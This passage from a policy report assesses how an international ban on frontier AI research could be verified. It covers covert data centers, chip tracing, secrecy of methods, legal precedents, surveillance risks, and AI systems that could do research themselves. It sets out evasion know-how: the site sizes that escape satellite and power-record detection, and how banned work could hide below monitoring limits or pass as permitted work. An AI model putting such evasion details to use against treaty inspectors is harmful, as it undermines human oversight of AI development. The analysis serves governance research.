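Scher considers secret data centers the most difficult challenge, and the evidence on detection supports this. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how well existing detection methods work as sites get smaller. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment, which looks out of place on such a small building. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of coolers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container.

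In one test, software that looks for data centers in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Small sites are also hard to pick out from electricity records, because millions of ordinary businesses use as much power as 100 H100s. The 10,000-chip figure comes from a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better. But the figure applies only to sites that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s could go undetected if it were deliberately hidden.

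Sales records can help trace AI chips to their owners, but not every chip. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

A covert project could train a large model at a site too small for satellites to find. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s would perform about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, roughly ten times what DeepSeek used to pretrain V3. Developing new methods would be even harder to detect. Of the methods on Barnett's list whose hardware is known, half needed eight H100s or fewer, less than a thousandth of the satellite limit.

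New chips are easier to control, because a handful of companies make the advanced parts and inspectors could track each chip from the factory. The hidden stock would then be limited to chips diverted before the agreement began. Those chips would age, but better methods would let them do more. If the compute needed for a given capability fell to a third each year, one that needs 100,000 H100s today would need fewer than 10,000 in just over two years. Banning research would also help inspectors find violators, because dangerous projects would still need many chips.

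### Keeping existing methods secret

A treaty could also try to stop today's methods from reaching covert projects. Scher suggests that AI companies secure their algorithms and valuable data, including high-quality RL environments. A covert group would then have to start from what the open-source community knows, which is perhaps several months behind the frontier. Under Plan A, by contrast, almost all research would be published.

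Secrecy would delay a new covert project at the start, but it would not help inspectors tell whether the project was making progress later. It would also come too late for MLA, Muon and GRPO, which are already public. To keep newer methods secret, companies would need something like RAND's stricter security levels.

Environment libraries are more promising, because a company can keep large files on guarded computers. But a treaty would also have to stop vendors from selling the same environments to several labs, and the vendors' staff would still know how to build more.

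Inspection also makes it harder to keep methods secret. Inspectors from both countries would read the training code, and they could remember a short method even if they could not take storage devices away. Automated review would reduce this risk. AI Frontiers argues that states can already steal such secrets through spies and cyberattacks, so inspection would add little risk. This is plausible for the US and China, which have large intelligence services, but the argument is weaker if the aim is to keep methods from everyone else.

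### Which advances leave traces

The comparison below is this report's own, based on the cases in earlier sections. Scher does not sort the 28 mechanisms by type of advance.

| Advance | Physical traces | Financial traces | Staffing traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short optimiser rule | Almost none | Almost none | One person or a small team |
| Environment library made by experts | Few until training starts | Payments to vendors and contractors | Many experts and reviewers |
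| Environment library made by AI | Some chip use | Small | A small team |
| Chip-specific code | The chips it runs on | Modest, apart from the chips | A few specialists |
| Method that needs large runs | A large cluster, its power and its cooling | Large purchases of chips and power | Engineers and data center staff |

A short optimiser rule is the hardest kind of advance to police. One person with one chip could discover something like Muon and pass it on in a page of text. Neither payment tracking nor searches for hidden data centers would detect this. A colleague might report it, but the person might be working alone.

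Inspectors would have a better chance of catching a developer who used Muon's update rule. Its code looks nothing like AdamW's, so a reviewer would notice it in a monitored run, and the finished weights can also reveal its use. Inspectors could still miss a hidden cluster. Under the draft's assumptions about speed, 16 H100s could repeat Moonshot's 8 × 10²² FLOP test in about two months. That run would be illegal without approval, but the chips would be below the limit for monitoring.

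An expert-made environment library is much easier to notice, because many people have to write and check the tasks, and any of them could become a whistleblower. A large library also costs millions of dollars, so investigators could follow the payments. AI-made coding tasks would leave far less evidence, because they are much cheaper and need few people. The finished files are also easy to hide. Inspectors would probably do better to look for the training, because DeepSeek's reasoning training for R1 used about six times the compute that the draft allows for further training of an existing model.

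Chip-specific code is useful only to someone with the chips, so the natural way to check compliance is to track the chips. Testing methods for dividing work between chips often requires dozens or hundreds of them, even if the tests are short. A limit on total FLOP would miss such tests, but the 16-chip limit would put many of them on monitored clusters. The main difficulty is that banned research could be disguised as permitted work. A company that is allowed to serve existing models has a good reason to make its code run faster, and some of that code could also speed up training. Testing the finished model for unexplained improvements would not help much, because faster code can produce exactly the same model.

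A method that helps only in large training runs is the easiest to control, because a violator needs a large cluster to benefit from it. Small experiments can still lead to such a method, as they did with the transformer, and its discoverer could keep it secret until the agreement collapsed. The coalition would then face a sudden jump in capability from a method it had never seen.

A research ban is therefore most effective against advances that would spread slowly anyway. Ideas that can be explained briefly are harder to stop, and harder to contain once someone has had them.

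### Can governments ban AI research at all?

In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), a talk given before the draft came out, Scher calls a ban on AI research "only a little crazy". In reply to people who say such a ban is impossible, Scher points out that governments already forbid research on biological weapons and control information about nuclear ones. Under the American Atomic Energy Act, information about nuclear weapons can be secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even someone who has never worked for the government.

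The legal basis is weaker than these precedents suggest. In 1979 the US government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case before a higher court could rule. A later case on encryption software also ended without a ruling from the Supreme Court. Scher accepts that it is unclear whether such bans violate the constitutional protection of free speech, and says that verifying the research ban is one of the plan's weak points.

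Weapons research is also an imperfect comparison, because few companies had a commercial interest in nuclear bomb designs, while AI research supports a huge industry and much of it is already public. The precedents show that a ban is legally conceivable, but they provide little evidence about whether a ban on AI research would work.

### Surveillance and lost research

A government that can enforce a research ban could use the same tools against its critics. Inspectors might read researchers' code, monitor their work computers, track their jobs and question them about their ideas. Scher lists political repression and the suppression of legitimate research among the main risks. Scher thinks whistleblower schemes would intrude little but other measures would need extremely careful safeguards.

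Scher and colleagues reply that the present course carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule. If a company builds a superintelligence that it can control, between one and ten people might hold unrivalled power. This reply has some force, but it assumes that someone could control the AI, and Scher and colleagues also argue that nobody is on track to do so. Even if the reply is right, the monitoring itself would be no safer. International oversight and narrow legal powers would help more, but the draft leaves many of those details open.

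The ban would also stop some useful work. Scher and colleagues want the restrictions as narrow as possible, but concede that they may have to be "somewhat broad within AI". They exempt research on specific applications, and officials could approve larger training runs for purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars. A ban on better chip manufacturing could still affect other industries, because some of the processes used to make AI chips are also used for phone chips.

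### Where would the line be?

The draft restricts research that would "materially advance" AI towards superintelligence, and nobody can measure that beforehand. GRPO brought only a modest improvement when DeepSeek published it, but a year later it was central to R1. An official reviewing the original paper might well have allowed it. An official who tried to avoid such mistakes would have to ban a lot of research that would never have produced a material advance.

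Data is even harder to classify. A set of programming tasks can train a model to repair business software, but the same skill helps it do AI research. Scher suggests limiting the amount of AI-written training data or the subjects it covers, but acknowledges that it may be difficult to define which improvements in data are prohibited.

The draft proposes an official body to interpret the rules, answer researchers' questions and move the boundary as the field changes. Its head could make urgent changes immediately, but they would lapse after 30 days unless the US and China approved them. Researchers in sensitive areas could also register their plans before starting. These measures would prevent many accidental violations and make it harder to claim to have misunderstood the rules. They would also give officials a lot of discretion, and cautious researchers would probably avoid anything near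 the boundary.

### AI systems that need no human experts

The strongest practical objection is that AI could do the research itself. Interviews, job records and whistleblowers are useful for checking compliance because frontier research needs rare human experts. If an AI can replace those experts, a covert project needs only chips and a copy of the AI's weights, and it has no human researchers who might talk to a journalist or seek asylum.

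Scher agrees that this would make verification harder, and suggests preventing such systems from being built or from spreading. For example, a treaty might limit computer code to 5% of a model's training data. Monitored chips could run only approved models, or inspectors could check every request for signs of banned research. Scher also notes that closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than closely monitoring people.

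These measures would have been easier to introduce in 2025. The draft concentrates on training because AI systems in August 2025 did not clearly seem able to advance research substantially by themselves. By autumn 2026, AI may have caused most of Anthropic's recent acceleration. Scher and colleagues had warned that once such systems exist, governments must control their use as well as their training. A limit on code in future training data would not affect existing models, and anyone who has downloaded a capable open-weight model can run it on a few hidden chips.
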